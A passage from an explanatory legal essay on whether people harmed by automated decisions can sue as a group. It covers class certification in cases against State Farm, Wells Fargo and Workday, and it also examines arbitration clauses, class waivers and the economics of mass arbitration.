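| State Farm's appraiser | $14,432 | $58 less |
| Clippinger's appraiser | $17,757 | $3,267 more |
| Third appraiser | $18,476 | $3,986 more |

Clippinger's appraiser agreed to the third figure, which made it binding, and State Farm paid the difference. Refunding the deduction of $790 to $940 on each comparable van would have given her less than $1,000, while the appraisal gave her more than four times that. But her lawyers proposed using the refund to calculate damages for the whole class, including people whose cars the software had undervalued for other reasons.

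Judge Eric Murphy, writing for the majority, accepted that the haggling question probably has the same answer for every customer, because it concerns the market average. But nothing in the policy forbade the deduction, and he agreed with the Chamber of Commerce that a wrong deduction doesn't prove an underpayment. A jury's verdict for State Farm on haggling wouldn't end the case either, because a particular customer could still show that the company had paid him too little. Someone would therefore have to value each car, whichever side won on haggling.

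The trial judge had tried to avoid this by rerunning State Farm's own reports without the deduction. The majority compared his solution to the "Trial by Formula" that the Supreme Court had rejected. Congress has said that rules of procedure may not change substantive rights. State Farm had the right to prove a car's value with other evidence, such as an appraisal or a different price guide.

Judge John Bush, who joined the majority, added that the customers' interests conflicted. Someone whose car was worth much more than the software's figure would do better with an appraisal, while someone whose car was worth less would prefer a quick refund. He doubted that one person could represent both.

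### The dissent and a verdict in Arkansas

Judge Julia Gibbons, writing for the seven dissenters, thought the majority had answered a claim that Clippinger hadn't made. Clippinger wanted State Farm's own valuations with one disputed step removed, and that step could only lower the figure. Gibbons reasoned that if the step had no basis in fact, every customer in the class received too little.

The majority answered that an error elsewhere in the report might have made up for the deduction. Gibbons replied that unrelated increases can't justify it. Suppose a van deserves $500 extra for its equipment. State Farm owes that $500 whether or not it also takes off $850 for haggling, so the final figure is still $850 too low. This reply is good if the increase was correct, but weaker if the software overvalued the van by mistake, because the customer may then have received full value despite the deduction.

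She also pointed out that, as State Farm conceded, the majority's reasoning might block a class action even if an insurer valued cars by throwing darts at a board.

In *Chadwick v. State Farm*, a class action over the same deduction, an Arkansas jury had already found in June 2025 that using it broke State Farm's contract with every member of the class. The jury set the damages at the difference the deduction made to each report. The judge planned to fit any small trials over individual damages into two weeks, with help from magistrate judges. In March 2026 he gave preliminary approval to a settlement. The case shows that a court can manage such a trial, though it doesn't settle whether the trial deprives State Farm of a defence it is entitled to.

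The judges disagree partly about what an average can prove. Suppose that the haggling deduction is $850 and has no basis, and that the rest of the software's calculation is right on average, with errors that follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of $2,000. About 66% of customers would then receive less than their cars were worth, compared with 50% without the deduction. The other 34% would still receive at least full value. Yet State Farm would save an average of $850 a car, or $76.5 million on 90,000 cars.

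The majority is right that nobody could pick out the underpaid customers without looking at their cars. But deterrence depends on the total underpayment, which an expert could estimate fairly well. Under Gilles and Friedman's theory, State Farm would pay that total regardless of how much each customer lost. Rule 23 doesn't allow that because it only combines claims that people already have. Given what State Farm promised, the majority probably has the better legal argument, but the result is bad for deterrence because a customer who demands an appraisal must pay for one appraiser and half the cost of another, which makes little sense over $850.

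Plaintiffs can sometimes use averages instead of individual proof. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Supreme Court let workers at a pork plant use an expert's estimate of the average time they spent putting on protective gear, because the company hadn't kept records of that time and each worker could have relied on the same estimate when suing alone. By contrast, a jury deciding the value of one wrecked car usually has better evidence than a market average.

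### When the law dictates the method

Federal appeals courts in five other circuits (the Third, Fourth, Fifth, Seventh and Ninth) had already rejected classes over similar car valuations. Four of their cases involved the insurer Progressive and one involved USAA. Judges dissented in the Fourth and Ninth Circuits. Appeals courts in four more circuits declined to review orders that certified such classes, which let the cases continue without endorsing the orders.

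Two classes succeeded against State Farm because, unlike in Clippinger's case, state law removed the need to recalculate each customer's payment. In *Jama v. State Farm* (2024), the Ninth Circuit treated a Washington State regulation on how insurers must calculate a car's value as forbidding any deduction for haggling, so each customer's loss was the exact amount of the deduction. In *Hicks v. State Farm* (2020), Kentucky homeowners challenged a deduction for the cost of labour in repairing damaged houses. Kentucky law prohibited the deduction and also stopped State Farm from taking back any overpayment elsewhere in the estimate. The Sixth Circuit upheld the class because State Farm had no right to recalculate the payment for each house.

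A regulator can turn thousands of individual disputes into one by writing a rule about the method used to make the decisions. Advance regulation and class actions may work better together than either side of the debate between them suggests. A regulator that forbids a particular deduction doesn't have to inspect every valuation, because private lawyers can sue over the valuations that include that deduction.

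A company can also create a common question by making a promise about its own methods, as UnitedHealth did when it told members that clinicians would make decisions about their care. On that point, UnitedHealth's patients have a better chance of certification than State Farm's customers did, but the patients still need a way to measure damages that works for everyone.

### Loan software with thousands of rules

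Wells Fargo used an automated system called CORE to assess mortgage applications. The plaintiffs wanted to represent at least 119,100 minority applicants who applied for home loans between 2018 and 2022, according to HousingWire's *Mortgage underwriting algorithm at heart of Wells Fargo's racial disparity lawsuit*. They said the bank had turned these applicants down even though its own scoring system, or one of the federal mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, had initially approved them.

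In 2025, Judge James Donato refused to certify the class in the Wells Fargo redlining case because the applicants hadn't established commonality (Northern District of California, *Order re Class Certification*). Lending decisions could involve up to 14,000 rules. He accepted that complexity alone doesn't prevent certification, as the ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported, but with so many rules he wanted a good explanation of what had caused the racial disparity. He applied the Supreme Court's test from the Wal-Mart case and saw no "glue" that would give every applicant the same answer to the question "why was I denied", according to National Mortgage News' *Judge nixes class action bid in Wells Fargo redlining case*.

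This ruling shows that one algorithm may not be one policy. In CORE, a rule about self-employed borrowers might have caused one rejection and a rule about property values another, so changing either rule would have helped only some applicants. A program that combines every factor into one score may be easier to challenge as a whole, even if nobody can explain the score, because everyone received the same kind of treatment.

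Title VII lets job applicants treat an employer's whole decision process as one practice if they can show that its parts can't be separated for analysis. The lending statutes have no such provision.

Donato said individual lawsuits were the alternative, according to Jonathan Stempel of Reuters. A home loan is worth far more than a $900 deduction, so some applicants might sue on their own. But each would need an expert to find the relevant rules among thousands, and the expert would charge about as much for one applicant as for 119,100.

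In a similar case, Judge Leonie Brinkema rejected the class claims against Navy Federal Credit Union in 2024, before the plaintiffs could gather evidence on how it approved mortgages. She thought the circumstances of each application were too individual. Duane Morris' *Virginia Federal Court Rejects Class Claims In Navy Discrimination Suit* (2024) explains that she still let the nine named plaintiffs pursue disparate impact claims on their own, because they had plausibly linked the unequal approval rates to Navy Federal's underwriting. This is awkward because the nine must prove an effect on non-white applicants in general, which requires the same data as a class action, but can recover only for themselves.

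### How Mobley got a nationwide group

A disparate impact claim is better suited to group treatment than Clippinger's contract claim because each person has to prove an unequal effect on a group. Mobley would need statistics about other applicants even if he sued alone. This point was central to Judge Lin's May 16, 2025 decision to preliminarily certify a collective action for people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 24, 2020.

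Lin treated Workday's AI recommendation system as one policy. She reasoned that whether it disadvantages older applicants has the same answer for all of them, however much weight each employer gives its recommendations. Workday objected that it doesn't recommend anybody, so the group had no members. Lin pointed to its Candidate Skills Match tool, which grades an applicant's fit as strong, good, fair or low, and wrote that an applicant graded low could count as someone Workday hadn't recommended.

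Workday also objected that employers can switch its AI features off. Lin dealt with this by defining the group to include only people whose applications Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened without recommending them for hire. The employer must also have received the result, unless Workday rejected the applicant automatically. People don't qualify if an employer filtered them out using only its own criteria.

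The Northern District of California applies a lenient standard at this first stage, so Mobley needed substantial allegations rather than proof. Workday wanted Lin to demand more because the two sides had already exchanged some evidence. She refused, partly because a stricter standard would let a defendant hold back important documents until after the ruling. She left Workday free to show later that its AI doesn't work in a unified way.

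More than 15,000 people have since joined. Workday had suggested that notices might invite hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million were eligible, 15,000 would be 0.015% of them. A damages class would include everyone eligible who didn't opt out, so the choice of procedure could change the size of the case several thousandfold.

### What pooled results can hide

Workday argued that its tools might affect older applicants differently at different employers. Lin replied that the same is true of almost every large disparate impact case. A national employer's practice may do no visible harm in some regions, but plaintiffs can still prove its net effect with statistics. She cited a case in which Costco unsuccessfully asked a court to study promotions region by region.

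But the net effect has to be measured with a fair comparison. In the earlier example of two employers, pooling the results produced a gap, 18% against 42%, even though each employer treated older and younger applicants alike.

Pooling can also hide discrimination. Here the older applicants do worse in both jobs but better overall, because most of them applied for the easier one:

| | Older applicants who advance | Younger applicants who advance |
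|---|---|---|
| Job A | 1 of 20 (5%) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) |
| Job B | 32 of 80 (40%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Combined | 33 of 100 (33%) | 22 of 100 (22%) |

Statisticians can correct for this by calculating how many older people would advance in each job if age made no difference. In the table, 11 of the 100 applicants for job A advance, so 2.2 of the 20 older applicants would be expected to advance. In job B, 44 of 100 advance, so the expected number for the 80 older applicants is 35.2. The expected total is 37.4, but only 33 older applicants advance, a shortfall of 4.4. For the two employers in the earlier example, the expected and actual numbers are both 180, so there is no shortfall.

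An expert can add up such shortfalls across thousands of jobs and present one figure for the whole group, so having to compare people within each job doesn't rule out a group lawsuit. It would be a bigger problem if the tool disadvantaged older applicants at half the employers and favoured them at the rest. The total could then be close to zero, or it could be large because of a few employers, and no single answer about the tool's effect would apply to everyone. Lin might have to divide the group by employer or by type of job.

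### Workday's filings of November 2026

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs also asked Lin to certify the lawsuit as a class action. They allege that Workday's tools harm Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). They also say that Workday trains its AI on data about employers' existing workforces, which could lead it to repeat old biases. Workday disputes this.

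If true, the allegation helps the plaintiffs sue as one group because it offers a common explanation for bias at many employers. It also hurts them, because a model trained on data from a mostly young workforce might behave differently from one trained on data from an older workforce.

Workday responded on November 10 with two filings, one opposing the proposed classes and the other asking Lin to break up the age collective (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday says the lawsuit challenges three separate features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the employer's opening, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built the features and trained them on different data, and each customer decides which to turn on and how to configure them.

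If that is accurate, it is probably Workday's best argument against treating its AI as one policy. Fetch seems especially different because it finds people who applied in the past. But Lin could certify a separate class for each feature, and Workday would then need another reason why one feature's results can't be studied as a group.

Workday also argues that whether it acted as an employer's agent depends on the job. Lin earlier allowed the claim that employers had delegated part of the decision to Workday, but the plaintiffs now need evidence of it. If one recruiter read every application and another read only those with high grades, Workday may have had very different roles in the two decisions. Such differences among recruiters raise the same problem as the differences among store managers in Wal-Mart.

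Workday also points to applicants' own accounts, in which they report rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This shows that a rejection isn't good evidence that Workday's AI was responsible. We can infer very little from it about whether the AI is biased, because rejection is normal everywhere. BIN 1230 reports the plaintiffs' figures for 2024 as more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting product and more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. A useful comparison would need the success rates of similar older and younger applicants at both kinds of employer.

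Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and didn't analyse age, because the data from discovery didn't include it. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined. More than 15,000 people may therefore each have to show that they meet the definition that made the group look uniform in 2025. Some of the proof should be in Workday's systems. The company told Lin in 2025 that it could see which customers had enabled AI features and, if a customer consented, look up an applicant's grade.

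Difficulty checking records may not by itself prevent people from suing as a class. The Tenth Circuit held in 2026 that a class can be defined clearly enough even if identifying its members takes a lot of work with records, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Class Action Litigation Newsletter Summer 2026* (2026). That decision doesn't bind Lin, whose court is in the Ninth Circuit. She will hear both of Workday's requests on March 9, 2027.

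### Class members who suffered no harm

Even a certified class can later lose most of its members. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the credit bureau TransUnion used software that compared people's names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The software wrongly flagged 8,185 class members as possible matches. The Supreme Court held that the inaccurate flags had caused a real injury only to the 1,853 members whose reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses, because no outsider had seen the false alerts in the others' files.

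A low match score that an employer never receives is much like the unseen alerts. Lin's definition avoids the most obvious version of this problem by requiring that the employer received the result or that Workday rejected the person automatically. But a recruiter may receive a score and never look at it.

In *Healy v. Milliman*, the Ninth Circuit ruled on January 9, 2026 on when class members must prove their injury. Milliman sells reports on people's medical histories to insurers. James Healy said that Milliman had put other people's medical records in applicants' reports and that insurers had treated the applicants worse as a result. His class covered people whose reports had a mismatched Social Security number and a medium or high risk rating, according to the National Law Review.

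The trial judge ruled for Milliman on part of the case because there was no direct evidence that every class member had suffered harm. The Ninth Circuit agreed that the class needed evidence of this at summary judgment and couldn't wait until after a trial. But it sent the case back because the judge had been wrong to require direct evidence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Cir. Clarifies Injury Standard in Class-Wide Damages Suits* (2026). Circumstantial evidence can be enough. In a case like Healy's, it might show that insurers routinely charge more or refuse cover when they receive a high risk rating.

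Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represented State Farm against Clippinger, notes in its *Class Actions 2025 Fourth Quarter Update* (2026) that the decision directly concerns only summary judgment. The firm expected companies and plaintiffs to argue over what it means for certification. The Ninth Circuit has since answered much of that question in *Solano v. The Kroger Co* (2026). Fred Meyer, a grocery chain, had wrongly collected bottle deposits and argued that customers who got refunds had no injury. The court upheld the class anyway, because one named plaintiff with standing is enough at certification.

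These rulings leave Mobley's group in a reasonable position for the March hearing but a harder one afterwards. In her 2025 order, Lin wrote that applicants who want an injunction need only show that they couldn't compete on equal terms and plan to apply through Workday again, not that they were qualified. She acknowledged that qualifications could matter for damages. Applicants who never had a realistic chance of the job may therefore be able to help get the software changed but receive no money themselves.

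*Wit v. United Behavioral Health* shows how the same problem can affect the remedy. United Behavioral Health, part of UnitedHealth Group, used written guidelines to decide whether to cover treatment for mental illness and addiction. After a trial, a judge found the guidelines stricter than accepted medical standards and ordered the company to reprocess about 67,000 denied claims. No patient would have to prove in court that they deserved treatment, because the company would decide each claim again under proper rules.

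The Ninth Circuit rejected this approach for the benefits claims in 2023. It agreed that the patients had standing, but held that using the wrong guideline didn't automatically entitle a patient to a new decision. She also had to show that the faulty part of the guideline had affected her claim and that she might have qualified without it, since some patients would have lost for other reasons.

This matters for automated systems because a firm can often correct a faulty rule and rerun the old cases at little cost. Plaintiffs may be able to keep that remedy by defining the class more narrowly, for example by including only people whose denial letters gave the challenged rule as the sole reason. That would leave out some people the rule harmed, and it would work only if the letters gave the real reasons.

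### What injunctions and fixed damages can rescue

A class seeking an injunction avoids much of what defeated Clippinger, because shared questions needn't predominate over individual ones. Some of State Farm's supporters had asked the Sixth Circuit to rule that the haggling question wasn't common to the class at all. The majority declined to decide the point, observing that such a ruling might also prevent a class from seeking an injunction against the deduction.

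Even so, Clippinger might have trouble getting that order. A plaintiff who seeks an injunction must face a real threat of future harm, and few people can show that they are likely to wreck another car soon. Job applicants are in a better position because many of them will apply through Workday again within weeks. According to Greenberg Traurig, a federal appeals court reaffirmed in 2026 that one member with standing is enough to certify an injunction class, so the others don't need to show the same threat.

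Courts can also certify a class for a single issue and leave the rest for individual cases. In *McReynolds v. Merrill Lynch* (2012), the Seventh Circuit let about 700 Black stockbrokers litigate together over whether two company-wide policies had an unlawful disparate impact. Judge Posner, who had warned about pressure to settle in the blood products case, reasoned that the brokers could bring separate claims for their losses if they won on the common issue. Separate claims can work when each person has lost a large part of a salary, but an $850 deduction is too small to justify a separate trial.

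Fixed statutory damages are better suited to small losses because no one has to value each loss, but plaintiffs in federal court still need to show an injury. The jury in the TransUnion case awarded each class member $984.22 in statutory damages, or about $8.1 million in total. If only the 1,853 people whose reports went to other businesses could recover, the same award per person would total about $1.8 million. State courts don't have to follow the federal rule on standing, so plaintiffs with such claims may prefer to sue there.

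Fixed damages are also available only where a legislature has provided them. The credit reporting law provides them for willful violations, so Kistler's suit against Eightfold could seek a set amount for every applicant. Title VII has no equivalent, so members of Mobley's group would still have to prove their lost pay individually after winning on the common questions.

A firm that fears class actions can also change its contracts. Judge Bush warned in his opinion in Clippinger's case that insurers facing more such suits might add arbitration clauses and class waivers to their policies.

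## Arbitration clauses and mass arbitration

State Farm's customers argued for nearly six years about whether they could sue as a group. A company whose contracts contain an arbitration clause and a class waiver can often settle that question in months. The company asks the judge to enforce the contract, the judge pauses the lawsuit, and the person who sued has to take only their own claim to a private arbitrator.

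*Forced Arbitration in the Fortune 500* (Horton, 2025) opens with the case of Sheri Shelton, who made deliveries for Walmart. She sued over the pay of more than 14,000 drivers and sought about $17.8 million. Six months later the court sent her to arbitration, where her contract let her claim only for herself.

### How a class waiver ends a lawsuit

The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements unless ordinary contract law gives a reason not to. One such reason is unconscionability, meaning that a term is too unfair to enforce. Before 2011, most judges rejected class waivers on this ground when each person had lost only a small amount, because hardly anyone would go to arbitration over $30.

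AT&T tried to meet that objection with a clause that gave customers an extra $10,000 and twice their lawyers' fees if they won more in arbitration than the company had offered them. Lower courts still refused to enforce the waiver, reasoning that few people would bother to arbitrate. The Supreme Court sided with AT&T in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over about $30 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. It held that the Act stops judges from rejecting a class waiver as too unfair, and it didn't limit the ruling to clauses as generous as AT&T's.

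Two later decisions affect claims over automated systems. In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), the Court enforced a waiver even though proving the claim would have cost each plaintiff more than they could recover. A statistical study of a scoring system could easily cost more than one applicant's claim is worth. In *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), workers argued that federal labour law protects their right to act together, including in court. The Court rejected this argument 5–4, so an employer can make its staff bring their claims individually.

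Many contracts also have a delegation clause, under which the arbitrator decides whether the arbitration clause is valid and what it covers. A customer who wants a judge to decide those questions must show that the delegation clause itself is unfair. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that judges must respect a delegation clause even when the company's argument for arbitration is "wholly groundless".

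Horton collected 582 arbitration clauses from the 500 largest American companies. Among the companies that sell to individuals, 82% require at least some customers to arbitrate, and 53% of all 500 require at least some non-union workers to do so. About 77% of the clauses expressly ban class actions, and 78% delegate questions about the clause to the arbitrator. The 82% and 53% figures overstate how many people have lost access to court, because some clauses are very narrow. Hewlett Packard, for example, counts as having a consumer clause because of the rules for a sweepstake, but its customers can apparently still sue over a faulty printer.

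### Three recent orders

David Vanison completed more than 10,000 trips as an Uber driver. After customers reported unsafe driving and signs of alcohol or drug use, Uber suspended him twice, for two days each, and closed his account in January 2025. He denied the reports and sued for race discrimination. According to HCAMag's *Uber wins arbitration order in driver's race discrimination case*, he argued that the contract was one-sided and that 30 days was too short a time to opt out of arbitration. On May 12, 2026, Judge Timothy Kelly sent the case to arbitration without considering either argument, because a delegation clause required the arbitrator to decide them. It isn't clear whether software or a person decided to act on the customers' reports. Discovery in a lawsuit could have answered this publicly, but the outcome of Vanison's arbitration won't be public.

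In *Davis v. Experian Information Solutions, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2025), Darryl Davis accused the credit bureau Experian of selling loan applicants' phone numbers to other lenders. He sued under the credit reporting law that Kistler is using against Eightfold. But in July 2016 he had signed up for CreditWorks, a service run by a sister company, and its terms covered that company's affiliates, including Experian. Judge Haywood Gilliam held that the sign-up was enough to send the dispute to arbitration.

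*Hoover v. Cleo AI, Inc* (2026), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania, shows that a company can still get an arbitration agreement after a lawsuit has started. Customers sued a cash-advance app in 2023 over its fees. In 2025 two of the plaintiffs opened the app, saw a notice that the terms had changed and clicked "I agree". The new terms covered past disputes, and neither man opted out by email within the 60 days allowed. The judge paused their claims so that they could go to arbitration. A third plaintiff stayed in court because he had seen only an older screen, which didn't explain what action would count as agreeing.

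Courts can refuse to enforce arbitration agreements that a company obtains by misleading people during a class action. The judge found no sign that Cleo had done this, because it had used arbitration clauses since 2021 and showed the new screen to every user who hadn't yet accepted the terms. A class led by the remaining plaintiff would probably have to exclude everyone who clicked to accept the terms, which may be most of the app's current customers.

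Cleo's case is about fees and Experian's is about phone numbers, so neither is a challenge to an automated decision. The judges' reasoning would have been the same for such a challenge, because a clause that covers every dispute about a service also covers disputes about its algorithm.

### Why the main hiring and insurance cases are in court

An arbitration clause binds only people who agreed to it. Mobley applied to employers but is suing their software vendor, with which he had no contract. Tenants scored by a company like SafeRent usually have no contract with it either.

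This protection has limits, because state contract law sometimes lets a company use an arbitration clause in someone else's contract. American Airlines, for example, once tried to rely on the terms of the travel website Expedia. A hiring vendor could try the same with an employer's application form, or it could ask applicants to accept its own terms. Kistler applied to PayPal on pages with Eightfold's name in the web address, where such terms would have been easy to add.

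The health insurance customers do have contracts, but the rulings on UnitedHealth's and Humana's motions to dismiss weren't based on an arbitration clause. This suggests the plan documents had no clause the companies could use. For the employer health plans in the Cigna cases, federal rules let a plan require arbitration of a denied claim only as a step in its own appeals, and the patient can still sue afterward. Some states also ban arbitration clauses in insurance policies, so not every insurer could make the change that Judge Bush predicted.

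### Drivers and the exemption for transport workers

The Federal Arbitration Act doesn't apply to the employment contracts of transport workers "engaged in foreign or interstate commerce". This exemption could help drivers whose apps assign their work, set their pay or suspend their accounts.

In *Flowers Foods, Inc. v. Brock* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Angelo Brock, who collected bread and cakes from a warehouse in Colorado and delivered them to local shops. Flowers Foods had argued that the Federal Arbitration Act's exemption for transportation workers covers only people who cross a state line or load and unload vehicles that do. Justice Neil Gorsuch answered with an example in which one driver takes a load of cakes to the border, a second carries it ten feet across, and a third delivers it. Under the company's rule, only the second driver would be in interstate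 commerce, though all three were needed to move the cakes from one state to the other.

The decision probably helps people who deliver Amazon parcels on the last stage of a journey from another state. It helps people who deliver DoorDash orders from the local supermarket much less, as the arbitration scholar Imre Szalai explained in Bloomberg Law's *Justices’ Ruling Will Help Gig Workers Take Companies to Court* (2026). An appeals court had already held in 2022 that couriers who deliver local takeaway meals aren't exempt. Drivers like Vanison, who carry passengers around one city, also have a weak case for exemption.

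Companies have at least two ways around the ruling. They can contract with a small company owned by the driver, and appeals courts disagree about whether the exemption then applies. They can also rely on state arbitration law. Walmart's contract for its delivery drivers names a fallback law for every state in case the federal Act doesn't apply. But companies can't use a delegation clause to avoid the question of whether the Act applies. According to Greenberg Traurig, the Ninth Circuit held in 2026, in a case about a seasonal UPS driver, that a judge must decide whether the Act covers a worker before using it to order arbitration.

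### How mass arbitration works

Companies that banned class actions promised to arbitrate each claim separately, and around 2018 plaintiffs' lawyers began to hold them to that promise. The American Arbitration Association's *Mass Arbitration in Transition* describes how the association, the country's most widely named arbitration provider, now handles such cases. The association treats 25 or more similar consumer or employment claims as a mass arbitration if the lawyers on each side are coordinating them.

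1. A law firm recruits clients, often through online advertising, and files a separate demand for each of them.
2. Each side pays a flat starting fee.
3. A "process arbitrator" settles preliminary disputes, such as whether the claimants met the filing requirements and which version of the contract applies.
4. The cases that remain go forward individually, and both sides pay a fee for each one.
5. The AAA appoints arbitrators, who decide the claims one by one unless the contract provides otherwise. The two sides can negotiate a settlement of the whole group at any point.

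Most of the pressure comes from the fees. The American Arbitration Association's *2026 Consumer Mass Arbitration Fee Schedule* (2026) sets a starting fee of $8,125 for the business and $3,125 for all the claimants together, which counts towards later fees. JD Supra lists the other fees as of 2024, which may have changed slightly. The business paid $325 for each of the first 500 cases, falling in steps to $100 for each case beyond 3,000. It also paid $450 a case to appoint an arbitrator directly and $1,500 for a decision based only on documents. Claimants paid $125 a case for the first 500 and $75 after that, plus $50 for the appointment.

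With 10,000 claims, the running totals would be:

| Stage reached | Paid by the company | Paid by all claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | $8,125 | $3,125 |
| Cases go forward individually | $1,375,000 | $775,000 |
| Arbitrators appointed | $5,875,000 | $1,275,000 |
| Arbitrators decide on the documents | $20,875,000 | $1,275,000 |

The company would pay about $2,088 a case in fees, not counting its own lawyers, and each claimant would pay $127.50. If each claim were worth $850, as in a dispute over the haggling deduction on a used car, the claims would total $8.5 million. Paying everyone in full would then cost the company less than fighting every case to the end, even if it expected to win them all. If each claim were worth $50, the company would face the same fees over claims totaling $500,000.

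Companies used to owe these fees much sooner. The AAA once charged the delivery company Postmates about $9.4 million when 4,925 couriers filed claims. Under the consumer schedule above, the same number of claims would cost a company $8,125 at the start and $867,500 once they all went forward. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor estimates that the new rules save a business only about $700 on a case that goes to a full day's hearing. The changes therefore gave companies time to challenge weak filings but did not make it much cheaper to fight claims to a decision.

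### What happened to the claims in 2025

Consumers submitted 104,556 new demands to the AAA in 2025 as part of 81 mass arbitrations.

| Industry | New consumer demands |
|---|---|
| Entertainment and gaming | 42,299 |
| Retail | 32,203 |
| Financial services | 8,584 |
| Hospitality and travel | 8,527 |
| Telecommunications | 5,978 |
| All others | 6,965 |

The AAA also received 269 new demands from workers, in seven mass arbitrations. There had been about 280,000 demands of both kinds in 2024, but one large filing can change these totals a lot.

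In 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) closed 6,360 consumer cases that had reached the individual stage. About 72% settled, nearly all before an arbitrator was appointed, and 21% were withdrawn. Arbitrators decided fewer than 1% by an award. Workers were more likely to get a ruling, with awards in about 7% of 1,393 closed cases.

The American Arbitration Association reports industries but not what the claims were about, so readers can't tell from its figures whether any of these caseloads concerned an automated decision. More than 32,000 transport workers' cases reached the individual stage in 2025. Some of those workers may have been managed by software, but their claims could equally have been about overtime.

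Automated decisions don't fit mass arbitration very well. The National Law Review's *2025 Mass Arbitration Year in Review* (2025), written by a law firm that defends companies, explains that lawyers like privacy statutes because thousands of people have had the same experience and can claim fixed damages without proving a loss. Kistler's claim that Eightfold sold reports without the required notices has both features. A disparate impact claim has neither, and every claimant would need data about other people. Someone who doesn't know that software scored her also has no reason to answer a lawyer's advertisement. If she has no contract with the vendor, neither can force the other into arbitration.

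### How companies have responded

Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation, moved their customers' disputes to a new provider, New Era ADR. Under its rules, an arbitrator would decide three test cases (often called bellwethers) and apply the results to the common issues in all the others. The Ninth Circuit refused to enforce this in *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024). Mensch, in *Heckman v. Live Nation Entertainment*, describes four faults that the judges found:

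- The test cases could bind people who had taken no part in them and couldn't see the confidential results, while the company saw everything.
- Claimants had no right to discovery, and could submit only ten documents and a ten-page complaint.
- A party could appeal against an order to change its conduct but not against the refusal of one, which in practice helped only Ticketmaster.
- Individual claimants had little say in choosing the arbitrator.

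The Supreme Court left the decision in place in October 2025. Since then, courts have mostly accepted milder mass arbitration terms. Experian's contract groups similar claims into batches, with one arbitrator and one set of fees for each. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found batching fair enough to enforce the delegation clause, because one claimant's result doesn't bind the others. Batching also largely removes the pressure on the company to settle. If 10,000 claims were split into batches of 100 and each batch counted as one case, the company's total in the table would fall from $20.9 million to about $230,000, although an arbitrator would probably charge more for a batch than for one claim.

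The arbitration provider can also combine the claims itself. In *Jones v. Starz* (2025), JAMS, a large provider, put 7,300 video-privacy claims before one arbitrator. The streaming company might otherwise have faced more than $12 million in filing fees, according to the National Law Review. A customer asked the court to order a separate arbitration, but the Ninth Circuit refused. It distinguished combining people's claims from a class action, in which one person represents the rest. In *Carolus v. Coinbase* (2025), which the American Bar Association's *Managing Mass Arbitration Risk* (2026) mentions, a California judge also rejected a challenge to the AAA's rules for coordinating mass claims.

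Clauses that put non-binding test cases first are harder to assess, because the other claimants have to wait. If arbitrators heard 20 of 10,000 claims every six months, the last claimant would wait 250 years. One California judge upheld such a clause in 2025, partly because claimants could leave arbitration once a mass filing began. Another criticised a clause that gave claimants no way to escape an unreasonable delay.

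Some companies have refused to pay their arbitration fees. In *Wallrich v. Samsung* (2024), tens of thousands of people alleged that software on Samsung devices had collected facial data from their photos in breach of an Illinois privacy law. A trial judge ordered Samsung to arbitrate and pay its share of the fees. The Seventh Circuit reversed the order, holding that the claimants hadn't proved they had agreements with Samsung and that disputes over fees were for the arbitration provider to resolve. It's odd that Samsung benefited from doubt about whether its customers had accepted an arbitration clause that Samsung wrote. In 2025 the Second Circuit likewise overturned an order that X, formerly Twitter, pay more than $10 million in fees for its workers' claims.

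Refusing to pay arbitration fees is risky because the AAA may decline a company's future consumer cases, which could leave the company in court without a usable arbitration clause. Amazon chose to return to court. It dropped arbitration for its customers in 2021, after about 75,000 demands had left it with tens of millions of dollars in fees, and those customers could then bring class actions again.

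### Whether arbitration can do the work of a class action

Arbitration can suit someone with a clear claim of reasonable size. Under an earlier version of the American Arbitration Association's *Consumer Fee Schedule*, a consumer who files alone pays $225, and the business pays at least $1,775 plus $300 an hour for the arbitrator's time. Hearings now take place online by default, and arbitrators normally decide claims below $25,000 on documents alone. This process should be much faster than a class action, though the AAA's report on 2025 doesn't include the length of cases. In 2024, consumers who won an award in a mass arbitration received $10,131 on average. But only about 1% of closed consumer cases ended in an award that year, and the average excludes everyone who lost or settled.

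In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau compared arbitration with class actions over financial products. It found that arbitrators had awarded a total of about $172,000 to 32 consumers in AAA cases filed in 2010 and 2011, or about $5,400 each. Class settlements from 2008 to 2012 were due to pay about $1.1 billion to at least 34 million people, or about $32 each. The periods differ, and the study left out what people received in private settlements. Still, both supporters and critics of arbitration clauses can cite it, because consumers who won in arbitration received far more each, while companies that harmed many people owed far more in total under class settlements.

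Mass arbitration narrows that gap in cost, but it is a poor way to reward companies for being careful. The fees depend on how many people file, not on how badly the company behaved, so an insurer with a sound formula would face the same $20.9 million as one with a bad formula. Weak claims are also hard to remove early. Arbitrators dismissed fewer than 1% of the consumer cases closed in 2025, and under a rule the AAA adopted that May, they must consider the time and cost of a motion to dismiss before allowing one.

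A company's loss in arbitration also has less effect on later cases than a loss in court. Four employees of Aya Healthcare, a travel-nursing agency, challenged the same arbitration agreement before four different arbitrators. Two upheld it and two rejected it. When 255 more employees joined the lawsuit, the trial judge applied the two rejections to all of them, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in 2026 because each employee had agreed to a separate arbitration. Likewise, if an arbitrator found an algorithm unfair, that finding would not carry over to other people's arbitrations, and the company could go on defending the algorithm.

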